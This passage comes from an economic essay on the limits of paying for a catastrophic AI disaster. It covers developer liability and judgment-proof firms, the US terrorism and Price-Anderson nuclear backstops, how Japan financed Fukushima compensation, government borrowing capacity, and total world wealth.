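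An AI developer's promise to pay claims from its own market value would also be a self-bond. It could be weaker than the coal companies' promises because the event that created the claims could also destroy the developer's value. A fall in coal prices can reduce a coal company's value, but it does not itself damage the land.

### The judgment-proof problem

As in the $3 billion example, a judgment-proof company has too little reason to prevent the harm it cannot pay for. The economist Steven Shavell set out this problem formally in 1986. In his model, a firm with assets *A* might cause harm *H*. It spends *x* on care, and the probability of harm, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If the firm is liable for any harm it causes, it tries to minimize

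$$x + p(x) \times \min(A, H)$$

Society's cost is the same except that it includes the whole harm, *H*. When *A* is at least as large as *H*, the two costs match and the firm takes the right amount of care. When *A* is smaller, the firm ignores any harm above *A*.

Suppose a safety measure costs $800 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents an average of $5 billion of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But a firm with $100 billion of assets can't lose more than that, so it rejects the measure, which would save it an average of only $500 million a year.

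A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, can work better. If the law requires this measure, a firm that adopts it avoids all liability. A firm with $100 billion of assets would then save 1 percent of that, or $1 billion, so it would buy the measure. A firm with $50 billion of assets would still refuse, because it would save only $500 million.

A smaller effect, which Trout takes from work by the economist Randolph Beard, runs in the other direction. Victims of a disaster can't collect money that the firm has already spent on safety, so a firm that expects a disaster to bankrupt it gets its safety measures at a discount equal to the chance of the disaster. If that chance is 1 percent, a dollar of safety effectively costs the firm 99 cents, so the discount is too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

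#### Are trillion-dollar companies different?

Trout examines whether AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their investors might provide the money or might flee.

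Those company figures date from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Its cash alone is now more than 12 times the $20 billion, so it has moved firmly into the first group. Trout had earlier presented judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that other pressures, including the race for market share, probably matter more.

This conclusion depends on the size of the harm. The next table shows how much a firm would save by adopting a measure that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. The amount at stake is Anthropic's approximate cash in one column and its first-day market value in the other.

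| Harm | Average saving to society per year | Saving to a firm with $250 billion at stake | Saving to a firm with $1.75 trillion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | $5 billion |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | $1.25 billion | $8.75 billion |

Either firm has the right incentive to prevent a $20 billion harm. Whether a firm has the right incentive to prevent a $1 trillion harm depends on which figure better measures what it has at stake. At $100 trillion, even the richer firm has less than 2 percent of the incentive it should have.

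Market value is probably the better measure of incentives, though a poor measure of what victims could collect. Owners whose company goes bankrupt lose its future profits as well as its cash. Trout criticizes the simple model for leaving out those profits and everything a company's leaders care about besides money. On this view, a developer valued at a trillion dollars has unusually strong reasons to avoid a disaster.

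But liability may add little to those reasons. If customers and regulators would destroy $1.5 trillion of a developer's value after a disaster, its owners would lose that much even if no court ordered damages. A lawsuit would put only the remaining $250 billion at risk. Owners who stand to lose $1.75 trillion in a disaster may also stand to gain a similar amount by beating their competitors, which gives them a reason to take more risk.

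Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout is relying on intuition here, and there is evidence from other industries that limited assets do change behavior. Ringleb and Wiggins, whom Trout cites, found in 1990 that the threat of lawsuits over workers' exposure to hazardous substances had led to many more small companies in dangerous lines of work, apparently because a small company has little to lose. Boomhower found in 2019 that when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds, the ones that left the business tended to be small firms with poor environmental records.

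Large AI companies could use the same method by putting their riskiest work into a separate subsidiary. A parent company is normally no more liable for a subsidiary's debts than any other shareholder. If xAI is legally separate from SpaceX, people harmed by xAI may have no claim on SpaceX's $1.95 trillion. Trout considered xAI less likely to be judgment-proof partly because of Elon Musk's personal fortune, but Musk would not have to use it to pay xAI's debts. The well in the Gulf of Mexico also belonged to a subsidiary, and the governments that settled in 2015 made sure that BP's parent company guaranteed the payments.

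## What governments could pay

When a disaster exhausts insurers' funds and bankrupts the company responsible, the victims usually turn to the government. A government can pay far more than any company because it can tax a whole country's future income and borrow against it. But governments have promised very little of this money in advance. The US government's standing arrangements for terrorism and nuclear accidents commit tens of billions of dollars at most, while governments worldwide announced about $17 trillion of support during the COVID-19 pandemic. People have a legal claim to money promised in advance, whereas emergency aid depends on what politicians choose to do and what lenders will finance at the time.

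### Promises made in advance

#### The US terrorism backstop

The backstop that Congress created after the September 11 attacks repays insurers for part of what they pay after a terrorist attack. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, explained to Congress how it would divide a loss:

1. Insurers pay claims under their policies, as they would after a fire.
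2. The Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million in losses.
3. Total insured losses from terrorism that year must pass $200 million.
4. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums for the types of commercial insurance in the program. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that.
5. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor the insurers pay for anything more.

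This table shows who would pay if an attack caused an insured loss of $80 billion or $300 billion. The example uses an invented figure of $20 billion for the affected insurers' combined deductibles.

| Who pays | $80 billion loss | $300 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, through deductibles | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Insurers, 20% of the rest up to the cap | $12 billion | $16 billion |
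| Treasury, 80% of the rest up to the cap | $48 billion | $64 billion |
| Policyholders | nothing | $200 billion |

In the larger attack, policyholders would bear two-thirds of the loss even though they had insured against it. The cap protects insurers as well as the Treasury, which is partly why insurers are willing to sell the coverage. Congress has not changed the cap since 2002, and Webel calculates that it would be nearly $180 billion if it had risen with consumer prices.

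The Treasury would also get some of its money back. The law sets an amount that the insurance industry should eventually bear, about $53.3 billion for 2025. If insurers bear less, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the difference through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. In the $80 billion example, insurers would have borne $32 billion. The Treasury would collect about $30 billion, so most of its payment would in effect be a loan to the industry, and its final cost would be about $18 billion.

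The most the Treasury could pay in a year is just under $80 billion, and only if the deductibles were close to zero. This is about 4 percent of what the federal government borrows in a normal year, so the ceiling reflects what Congress was willing to promise more than what the country could afford.

The program would also not cover many of the losses from an AI disaster. An accident would not qualify as terrorism. A biological attack might qualify, but Webel points out that most commercial policies exclude biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological damage, and the Treasury repays insurers only for claims they owe. The program excludes homeowners', health and life insurance. The Congressional Research Service notes that it has included cyber-liability policies since 2016, though a cyberattack would still have to meet all the other conditions.

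This arrangement is untested, because no Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack. The program expires at the end of 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate did the same in September, but Congress must still reconcile the two bills (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The program lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015 because Congress missed an earlier deadline. Insurers had prepared by writing policies whose terrorism cover could end if the program did.

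#### Nuclear accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of the damaged reactor pays first for a nuclear power accident, then the owners of all the other reactors pay, and then Congress decides what to do about any remaining cost.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The owner's private insurer | $500 million |
| Secondary | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | about $15 billion |
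| Beyond that | Whoever Congress decides | no fixed amount |

These amounts come from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and add up to about $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the pool at more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a 5 percent surcharge the law allows for legal costs.

The secondary layer holds little or no money before an accident, because the statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, lets the owners defer all or most of this premium until afterward. Even then, no owner has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so the whole industry would supply about $2.3 billion a year and take more than six years to pay its full share. Victims of a $15 billion accident could wait that long unless somebody lent them the money.

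Because 95 reactors share the cost, a single owner's bankruptcy does little damage to the pool. The pool works less well if the accident hurts all the owners. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, and similar closures in the United States would cut the owners' income just when they had to start paying.

An accident that caused $40 billion of harm to the public would use up the pool and leave about $24.5 billion unpaid. Victims could not sue the reactor's owner for the rest, because the law limits the owner's liability to the size of the pool. Congress has committed to considering further compensation, but not to any amount. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a federal scheme for AI that draws on both this arrangement and the terrorism backstop.

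### How Japan paid for Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Japanese law made the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable for the damage without limit, and victims did not have to prove fault.

This rule was stricter than the American one, but TEPCO had far too little money to comply. The law required the company to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover for each plant. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had sold TEPCO that part of the cover, and it eventually paid 188.9 billion yen for two damaged plants.

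TEPCO now expects to pay 13.67 trillion yen in compensation, more than 70 times that cover, according to Japan IR (2026). This figure appears to include cleaning up contaminated land outside the plant. Dismantling the plant should cost another 8 trillion yen, according to The Nation's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning*. Together, these come to about 21.7 trillion yen, which is $136 billion at the exchange rate of early 2026, or more than $250 billion at the 2011 rate, when the yen was worth about twice as much. In late 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total at 23.4 trillion yen, including storage of contaminated soil.

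Even these figures may be too low. The government's estimate was about 11 trillion yen in 2013 and had nearly doubled by 2016. TEPCO does not expect to begin removing melted fuel on a large scale until at least 2037, and by mid-2025 it had removed less than one gram of an estimated 880 tons. Preparations for the removal led it to record a special loss of 903 billion yen that year and its largest April–June loss ever.

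TEPCO forecasts ordinary income of 168.3 billion yen for the 2026 financial year. If it spent that much on compensation every year, it would need 81 years to pay the 13.67 trillion yen. Bankruptcy would not have helped the victims much either, because TEPCO's bondholders, who had lent it about 5 trillion yen, had a legal right to be repaid before them.

#### Where the money came from

The government decided to keep TEPCO in business and pay the victims through it. In 2011 it set up a public body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, and gave it special government bonds that the corporation could exchange for cash whenever TEPCO needed money. The government borrowed to provide the cash, and the corporation passed it on as grants, which TEPCO used to compensate victims.

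In return, TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear power companies pay yearly contributions to the corporation, which uses the money to repay the government. Much of the money comes from electricity customers, including customers of companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Taxpayers pay the interest on the government's borrowing.

The corporation also bought 1 trillion yen of TEPCO shares in 2012, which gave the state control of the company. The government planned to recover about 4 trillion yen of clean-up costs by selling the shares at a profit. But all of TEPCO's ordinary shares were worth only about 1 trillion yen in spring 2026, according to Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Allocation from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Japan's taxpayers, like the victims of PG&E's fires, depend on the share price of the company that caused the harm.

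By March 2026 TEPCO had received 11.48 trillion yen in grants, about $72 billion. It still receives new grants, including 12.1 billion yen that month, according to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). In January the government approved a plan for TEPCO to cut costs by 3.1 trillion yen over ten years and sell about 200 billion yen of assets, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Cut 3.1-T.-Yen Costs over 10 Yrs under New Biz Plan* (2026). The asset sales would cover less than 2 percent of the compensation.

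The state helped mainly by allowing several decades for power companies, their customers and taxpayers to pay a bill that TEPCO could not pay. The total cost is less than 4 percent of what Japan produces in a year, so the country could manage it easily once the government decided to. TEPCO had unlimited legal liability, but the victims got their money because the government stepped in. The compensation alone is more than five times what the American scheme would provide before Congress had to decide whether to step in too.

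### What governments have paid in emergencies

#### COVID-19

By September 2021, governments had announced $16.9 trillion of measures in response to the pandemic, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). This is about 21 times the capital of the world's reinsurers. Around $10.8 trillion was extra spending and lost tax revenue, such as payments to households and wage subsidies. The other $6.1 trillion was loans, guarantees and investments in companies. Governments could expect to get much of that back, so $10.8 trillion is a better measure of what they gave away.

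Governments borrowed most of the money. The combined deficit of the world's governments rose from 3.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) in 2019 to 9.5 percent in 2020, according to figures the IMF published in April 2026. Their total debt rose from 82.1 to 97.4 percent of world GDP in one year, partly because GDP fell. Debt was still 93.9 percent of GDP in 2025.

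Rich countries borrowed far more freely than poor ones. Between 2019 and 2020, deficits grew by 7.2 percent of GDP in advanced economies but by only 1.3 percent in low-income countries. Poor countries were unlikely to have needed less money, but fewer lenders would finance them at interest rates they could afford.

The pandemic was also, in some ways, a good time to borrow. Interest rates were close to zero in most rich countries, and central banks bought much of the new debt. Factories, roads and power stations were intact, so output recovered quickly when people went back to work.

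#### The Second World War

The United States borrowed more heavily, relative to its economy, during the Second World War than in 2020. The federal deficit reached about 30 percent of GDP in 1943 and stayed above 20 percent for the next two years. In 2020, the combined deficit of federal, state and local governments was 14.1 percent. Federal debt held by the public (debt held outside the federal government's own accounts) rose from a little over 40 percent of GDP in 1941 to 106 percent in 1946. A deficit of 30 percent of GDP today would be more than $9 trillion.

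But the war made the American economy larger. Millions of people were out of work in 1940, and they went to work filling government orders in factories far from the fighting. Rationing left households with little to buy, so they saved and lent much of their income to the government. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, held down the interest rate on the debt until 1951. After a disaster that destroyed factories or killed workers, a government would have none of these advantages, except perhaps a central bank that could hold down interest rates.

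Global public debt peaked just after World War II at 132 percent of GDP, according to Reuters' *IMF sounds alarm about high global public debt, urges countries to build buffers* (2025). Governments never fully repaid much of it in real terms, because inflation reduced the value of what lenders got back. In Germany and Japan, inflation wiped out most of the wartime debt.

### How much a government could borrow

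*Fiscal capacity* is what a government could raise through taxes and borrowing without losing the ability to service its debt. The simplest estimate starts from the *primary surplus*, which is tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Let *d* be debt as a share of GDP, *s* the primary surplus as a share of GDP, *r* the interest rate and *g* the growth rate of the economy. Interest makes the debt grow, while economic growth makes it smaller relative to GDP. From one year to the next,

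$$d_{\text{next}} = \frac{1+r}{1+g}\,d - s$$

The ratio stays level when the surplus equals roughly (*r* − *g*) × *d*. A government that can't run a surplus that large will see its debt grow without limit. This gives the largest debt it can sustain:

$$\frac{\text{sustainable debt}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{largest lasting primary surplus}}{r-g}$$

Suppose a government could run a primary surplus of 2 percent of GDP forever, and the interest rate on its debt is 1 percentage point above the economy's growth rate. It can sustain debt of 2 percent ÷ 1 percent, or 200 percent of GDP. If it already owes 100 percent, it can borrow another 100 percent. If the gap between the two rates is 2 points instead, it can sustain only 100 percent and has no room left to borrow.

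| Lasting primary surplus | Interest rate minus growth rate | Sustainable debt | Room if debt is already 100% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP | 0.5 points | 400% | 300% |
| 2% of GDP | 1 point | 200% | 100% |
| 2% of GDP | 2 points | 100% | none |
| 1% of GDP | 2 points | 50% | none |

A very large disaster would worsen every number in the formula. Lower tax revenue and higher relief spending would reduce the surplus. Growth could slow for years, and lenders might demand a higher interest rate because they were less sure of being repaid. Existing debt would also rise relative to GDP. If GDP fell by 10 percent, a debt of 100 percent of GDP would become 111 percent, even without new borrowing. An estimate of fiscal capacity made in a normal year is therefore likely to be too high for the years after such a disaster, when the government would most need the money.

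#### When growth exceeds the interest rate

The formula gives no limit when the interest rate on government debt is lower than the growth rate, because a government could then run a modest deficit forever without its debt ratio rising indefinitely. Interest rates have often been below growth rates in many countries, and the IMF reports that this is still true for the world on average.

A government's interest rate depends on how much it borrows, which complicates some economists' conclusion that public debt is much less of a constraint than people think. A country may pay an interest rate below its growth rate when its debt is 60 percent of GDP, and a much higher rate at 180 percent. The IMF describes the present gap between interest rates and growth rates as narrow and says that continuing primary deficits, 2.2 percent of GDP worldwide, more than offset it. Policy Circle's *Global public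 debt nears danger zone* reports that a decade ago, governments' primary balances were more than 1 percent of GDP better than needed to keep debt stable, a margin that has almost disappeared.

#### Published estimates of the limit

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Fiscal Fatigue, Fiscal Space and Debt Sustainability in Advanced Economies*, tried to estimate the limit from how governments behave. They studied 23 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. As debt rose from moderate levels, governments typically raised taxes or cut spending to control it. At very high levels, this response weakened, because there is a limit to the austerity that voters and politicians will accept. The economists call this weakening fiscal fatigue.

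Lenders can foresee this fatigue, so they charge higher interest as a country nears it. Beyond some level of debt, no interest rate would make up for the risk of default, and the government could not borrow at all. The difference between that level and current debt is the country's *fiscal space*. Estimates from this work put the limits at roughly 150 to 260 percent of GDP, depending on the country, and showed little or no space left in Greece, Italy, Japan and Portugal.

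Greece defaulted in 2012 and Portugal needed a rescue in 2011, as the estimates would suggest, but Japan did neither. Its debt was still 206.5 percent of GDP in 2025, after falling for several years. The method seems able to identify countries in danger, but not the exact limit for any one country.

In *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2023), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that US federal debt held by the public could not exceed about 200 percent of GDP even under favorable conditions, and that 175 percent was a more realistic limit. The group argues that Japan can carry more debt because its households save more and so can hold more of it. Both US figures assume that lenders expect the government to fix its finances eventually. If lenders stopped believing that, a debt crisis could come much sooner.

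#### The room that remains

The Congressional Budget Office, which provides Congress with budget forecasts, expects federal debt held by the public to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. The debt would pass its 1946 record in about 2030, even without a war or disaster. The IMF's figure for the United States in 2026 is higher, at 125.8 percent, partly because it includes state and local governments. Fortune's (2026) figure of $39 trillion for the national debt includes what the federal government owes to its own accounts, such as the Social Security trust funds.

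US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, so increasing federal debt from 101 to 175 percent of GDP would raise about $24 trillion, and increasing it to 200 percent would raise about $32 trillion. The federal government could do this only once, and it would have to persuade lenders that it could reach and keep a primary surplus. It currently runs a primary deficit of about 2.5 percent of GDP, so moving to a surplus of 2 percent would require tax increases or spending cuts of about $1.4 trillion a year, plus whatever was needed to offset the disaster's effect on the budget.

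Nobody has a good estimate of how much more the world's governments could borrow in total. One rough approach is to assume that their debt could return to its postwar record of 132 percent of world GDP. The IMF expects it to be 95.3 percent in 2026, and world GDP is around $120 trillion, so governments could borrow about $45 trillion more. That is more than 50 times reinsurers' capital and nearly three times all the support governments announced during the pandemic.

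This figure is probably too high for the near future. The IMF expects public debt to reach 100 percent of world GDP in 2029, which would reduce governments' room to borrow by several trillion dollars. If several risks went wrong together, IMF (2026) estimates that debt could reach about 117 percent within three years. If a disaster struck with debt at that level, the same calculation would leave room for only about $18 trillion.

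A government facing destruction might, however, exceed any of these limits, as Britain did when its debt passed 200 percent of GDP in the 1940s. It could raise taxes sharply or take a share of household wealth, if that wealth had survived. Fiscal capacity depends partly on what people will tolerate, and they will tolerate more in an emergency. These figures therefore indicate an order of magnitude, tens of trillions of dollars, rather than a hard ceiling.

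### Why printing money does not remove the limit

A government that borrows in its own currency never has to run out of it, because its central bank can create as much as the government needs to pay its debts or compensate victims. The United States can do this, but that may not mean it could pay for a disaster of any size.

A government that can create the dollars it owes can always pay a debt of a fixed number of dollars, but creating money does not create the doctors, builders, food and electricity that victims need. If the economy cannot produce more, the new money raises prices, and whatever the victims buy leaves less for everyone else.

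Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and people spend $100 on them, so each unit costs $1. A disaster cuts production to 80 units, and the government prints $30 for the victims. If people spend all $130, each unit now costs about $1.63. The victims' $30 buys about 18 units, and everyone else's $100 buys about 62. The government has helped the victims by, in effect, taxing everyone else. It could never give the victims more than 80 units, however much it printed. If the disaster had destroyed 95 percent of production, the limit would be 5 units.

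New spending works better when people and machines are idle, because it can put them back to work. This is one reason wartime spending raised American output in the 1940s. During the pandemic, central banks' bond purchases helped governments support incomes in 2020 without much immediate inflation, but by June 2022 US consumer prices were 9.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Economists disagree about how much of that increase came from government support and how much from energy prices and broken supply chains.

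Inflation can also reduce the real value of existing debt, which gives a government more room to borrow. This works best when the debt has many years left at a fixed interest rate. The IMF reports that the United States has come to rely more on short-term debt, which it must keep replacing at current rates. Lenders who expected inflation would demand higher rates, so the government would gain less from inflation.

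### A loss of 40 percent of GDP

The size of a country's economy matters as much as the size of the disaster. Hurricane Melissa caused nearly $9 billion of losses in Jamaica in October 2025, over 40 percent of the country's GDP, according to PreventionWeb. Hurricane Katrina did more than twenty times as much damage in dollars, but that was about 1 percent of US GDP.

Jamaica was unusually well prepared. It had cut its public debt from more than 140 percent of GDP in 2013 to a little over 60 percent by running very large primary surpluses year after year. It had also arranged a catastrophe bond, which paid its full $150 million, and a policy with a regional insurance pool, which paid about $92 million. The two payouts together covered less than 3 percent of the losses.

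If Jamaica had borrowed the rest, its debt would have gone back above 100 percent of GDP, undoing most of a decade of saving. It also could not cover the gap by printing money, because it owes much of its debt in US dollars and has to import many rebuilding materials. Instead, the IMF, the World Bank and three regional development banks put together a package of up to $6.7 billion over three years, much of it in loans.

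A loss of 40 percent of US GDP would be nearly $13 trillion. The federal government might be able to borrow that much, by the Penn Wharton estimates, if lenders remained confident and had the money. Jamaica's lenders had the money because the hurricane had left their own economies almost untouched. If a disaster cost every country 40 percent of its GDP, the total would be about $48 trillion, slightly more than the rough estimate of what all governments could still borrow. Governments would also all be trying to borrow at once, from savers who had suffered the same disaster.

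## Total world wealth

Insurers, companies and governments all depend on people's savings and income, so the world's total wealth seems to be the most anyone could pay for a disaster. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated it at about $600 trillion in 2025, which is 750 times the capital of the world's reinsurers. But people could turn only a small part of it into payments within a few years.

Total world wealth already includes insurers' capital and the value of AI companies, because households own most companies' shares, directly or through pension funds. Government borrowing draws on the same wealth, since savers have to lend the money.

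### Three totals for one world

McKinsey's research institute draws up a balance sheet for the world, much as an accountant would for a company. The July 2026 edition has three main totals:

| Total | Value in 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Household net worth | $570 trillion | Everything households own, minus their debts |
| Real assets | $620 trillion | Property, infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property, whoever owns them |
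| Gross assets | nearly $1,800 trillion ($1.8 quadrillion) | Real assets plus every financial claim |

In principle, the value of the world's real assets equals its *net worth*, meaning its assets minus its debts. Every loan is an asset for the lender and a debt for the borrower, so loans cancel out in the world total. McKinsey gives $620 trillion for real assets but $600 trillion for net worth, and does not explain the difference. Small errors in the records of who owes what to whom could easily produce this 3 percent gap. Households own 95 percent of the $600 trillion.

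An example with only two households shows why the gross figure is so much larger. One owns a house worth $500,000 and owes $300,000 on its mortgage. The other lent the money, so it owns the mortgage.

| | Assets | Debts | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | $500,000 (house) | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Lender | $300,000 (mortgage) | none | $300,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

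Suppose a world contains two households and nothing of value except a $500,000 house. One household owns the house and owes the other $300,000. Their gross assets are $800,000 because that total counts both the house and the loan. If the households together owed a victim $600,000, they could hand over the house and would still be $100,000 short, even though their gross assets exceed the debt by $200,000. If the house burned down uninsured and the homeowner had no other way to repay the loan, both households would lose everything they had.

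Adding a bank makes the gross figure larger still. If the lender deposits its $300,000 in a bank, which lends it to the homeowner, the deposit and the loan both count as assets. Gross assets rise to $1.1 million, although there is still only one house.

McKinsey's $1.8 quadrillion total has the same three layers: $620 trillion of real assets, roughly as much again in financial assets held outside the financial sector, and $550 trillion in financial assets held by banks, funds and other financial firms. The total would grow if people lent each other more money, so it can't measure anyone's ability to pay.

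### A check from UBS

UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* covers 56 markets that the Swiss bank believes hold over 92 percent of the world's wealth. UBS adds up the financial assets and property of private individuals at year-end prices, then subtracts their debts. The total includes private pension funds but leaves out most state pensions and everything governments own or owe.

UBS gives no overall total. The amounts in its four wealth bands add up to $518 trillion, but its regional amounts add up to $492 trillion. The regional table probably contains an error, because it lists the Americas at $185 trillion but also at 40.6 percent of the total, and 40.6 percent of $518 trillion is about $210 trillion. If $518 trillion is 92 percent of the world's wealth, the whole is about $563 trillion, close to McKinsey's $570 trillion for households. The match is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates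 rely partly on the same official statistics.

UBS and McKinsey disagree more about growth. UBS found that personal wealth rose by 10.8 percent in 2025, while McKinsey found that household wealth rose by 7.3 percent. UBS warns that a weak dollar inflated its figure. The euro gained almost 9 percent against the dollar that year, so a German house whose price in euros stayed the same became almost 9 percent more valuable in dollars, without making it any easier for its owner to pay a German hospital bill.

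If exchange rates had raised all of Western Europe's $113 trillion in wealth by the same proportion, they would account for about $9 trillion of it, more than ten times reinsurers' capital. McKinsey found that wealth in Germany, France and Italy rose slightly in dollars but fell when measured without the currency effect.

### Why the world cannot sell everything

A household can raise money by selling its house or shares to another household. The world's households cannot all do this at once, because nobody outside the world can buy. Each sale leaves the world with the same houses and the same money, with different owners. If everybody tried to sell, prices would collapse.

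UBS estimates how much of people's wealth is liquid, meaning they could turn it into cash fairly quickly. In the eight countries it compares, the share ranges from 24 percent to 47 percent, and the United States has the highest. Most of the remaining wealth is in homes, life insurance and compulsory pensions.

If the same range applied everywhere, between $137 trillion and $268 trillion of household wealth would be liquid. But that is how much individual owners could sell in normal times. Bank deposits, for example, are liquid only because few depositors want their money back on the same day.

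Owners could also give assets directly to victims, as PG&E did with its own shares. This needs no buyer, so the argument about selling doesn't rule it out. According to UBS, 58 million people with more than $1 million each own about $251 trillion in total. A 10 percent levy on that wealth would transfer about $25 trillion.

Such a transfer could help a lot after a disaster in one country. But shares, like printed money, help victims only if other people consume less. If the disaster harmed everyone, the levy would mostly move losses from some victims to others.

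National borders would also make it harder to use the world's wealth to compensate victims. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) estimates that low-income and lower-middle-income countries have half of the world's people but only 7 percent of its wealth. Victims there would depend on the generosity of foreign governments, or on courts that could reach assets abroad.

### What a disaster would do to the total

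About half of household wealth is real estate, which a war or an earthquake can destroy. Even undamaged property can lose most of its value, because buyers pay for the income they expect from it. If that income grows at a steady rate, a simple estimate of the price is

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{next year's income}}{\text{return buyers require} - \text{growth rate of income}}$$

Suppose a building will earn $20,000 next year after costs. Buyers require a return of 5 percent and expect the income to grow by 1 percent a year, so the building is worth $500,000. A distant disaster then leaves the building undamaged but halves its expected income. Buyers now require 8 percent because the future looks riskier, and they expect no growth. The building is now worth $125,000, a fall of 75 percent.

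US shares look especially exposed to this kind of fall. McKinsey reports that US equity is worth 2.4 times companies' net assets, compared with around 1.0 in most other countries. If the US ratio fell to 1.0, the shares would lose 58 percent of their value, or more than $60 trillion. Foreigners own over a third of US equity, so they would bear much of the loss.

Higher profits and faster productivity growth could justify today's high valuations. The share of US output that goes to corporate profits is twice what it was before 2000. But McKinsey also lists disappointment about AI among the events that could cause a large fall in prices, and a serious AI disaster would probably have a stronger effect than disappointment.

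Rising prices also explain most of the recent growth in wealth. Households gained $40 trillion in 2025:

- **New investment**, such as buildings and machines, accounted for 20 percent, or about $8 trillion. This is after subtracting wear and tear.
- **Asset prices that outran general inflation** accounted for most of a further share of nearly 60 percent, or about $23 trillion.
- **General inflation** presumably accounts for most of the remaining $9 trillion or so.

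Shares made up 57 percent of the new wealth and real estate 15 percent, according to Lichtenberg's article *McKinsey* (2026) in Fortune. New investment contributed a smaller part of the growth than it did from 2000 to 2024, when it averaged 30 percent. So the dollar total has lately grown much faster than the stock of buildings, equipment and other things that could help people recover from a disaster.

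### Future earnings

Even if world wealth kept its value, it would not be a strict limit on payment, because the McKinsey and UBS totals exclude future earnings. A young doctor with no savings adds nothing to either total but could pay a great deal over a career.

Economists call the value of future earnings *human capital*. The World Bank estimates that it made up 60 percent of all wealth in 2020. Buildings, machines and other produced capital made up 32 percent, and natural resources 8 percent. For a worker of age *a*, the method is roughly

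$$\text{human capital} = \sum_{t=1}^{65-a} \frac{s_t\, w_t}{1.04^t}$$

Here *w* is the worker's expected pay in *t* years, allowing for the chance of having no job, and *s* is the chance of being alive to earn it. The World Bank assumes that everyone retires at 65. It bases future pay on what older workers with the same education earn now and assumes no general wage growth. Dividing by 1.04 for each year makes distant pay count for less.

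A 35-year-old who earned $40,000 a year until 65 would receive $1.2 million in total. The worker's human capital, which is the present value of those earnings, is about $690,000 before accounting for the risk of early death or unemployment.

If human capital is 60 percent of all wealth, it is worth 1.5 times everything else. Applying that ratio to McKinsey's $620 trillion of real assets gives about $930 trillion for human capital. This figure is rough because the World Bank and McKinsey value the other assets differently. *Global and Regional Trends in Wealth, 1995–2018* (Lange, Herrera and Naikal, 2021), from an earlier edition of the World Bank's work, puts the world's total wealth, including human capital, at $1,152 trillion in 2018.

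The World Bank's method probably understates future earnings. It covers only people who are working now, so it leaves out today's children and everyone born later, and it assigns no value to unpaid work such as childcare.

But people cannot sell their future earnings outright, and they need most of their pay to live on. Governments can tax some of that pay as people earn it. An extra 10 percent tax on the wages of all current workers would be worth about $93 trillion today if they kept working as before, but the youngest would pay it for 50 years.

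Human capital also disappears when workers die. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the workforce could destroy about $93 trillion of future earnings without damaging a single building. The survivors would need fewer homes and offices, so property prices would probably fall too.

### How much the world could mobilize

Yearly output is a better guide than wealth to what the world could pay soon. Most wealth is in use, as houses and factories are, so little of it is available to pay for losses. According to McKinsey's *Household wealth watch*, household wealth is 4.8 times world GDP, which implies output of about $119 trillion a year.

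Nobody knows how much output the world could divert to victims, but past efforts give some idea. The table applies them to an undamaged world economy:

| Effort | Amount | Share of a year's output | Share of world net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert one year's net new investment | about $8 trillion | 7% | 1% |
| Repeat governments' extra spending and tax relief during COVID-19 | $10.8 trillion | 9% | 2% |
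| Match US federal borrowing in 1943, relative to GDP | about $36 trillion | 30% | 6% |
| Match US federal borrowing from 1943 to 1945 | at least $83 trillion | 70% | 14% |

The wartime rows are probably too optimistic for a disaster. Suppose world output fell by 40 percent and governments diverted 30 percent of what remained to victims. Victims would get about $21 trillion in the first year, leaving only 42 percent of the old output for everything else, including food for the rest of the population and repairs to worn-out equipment.

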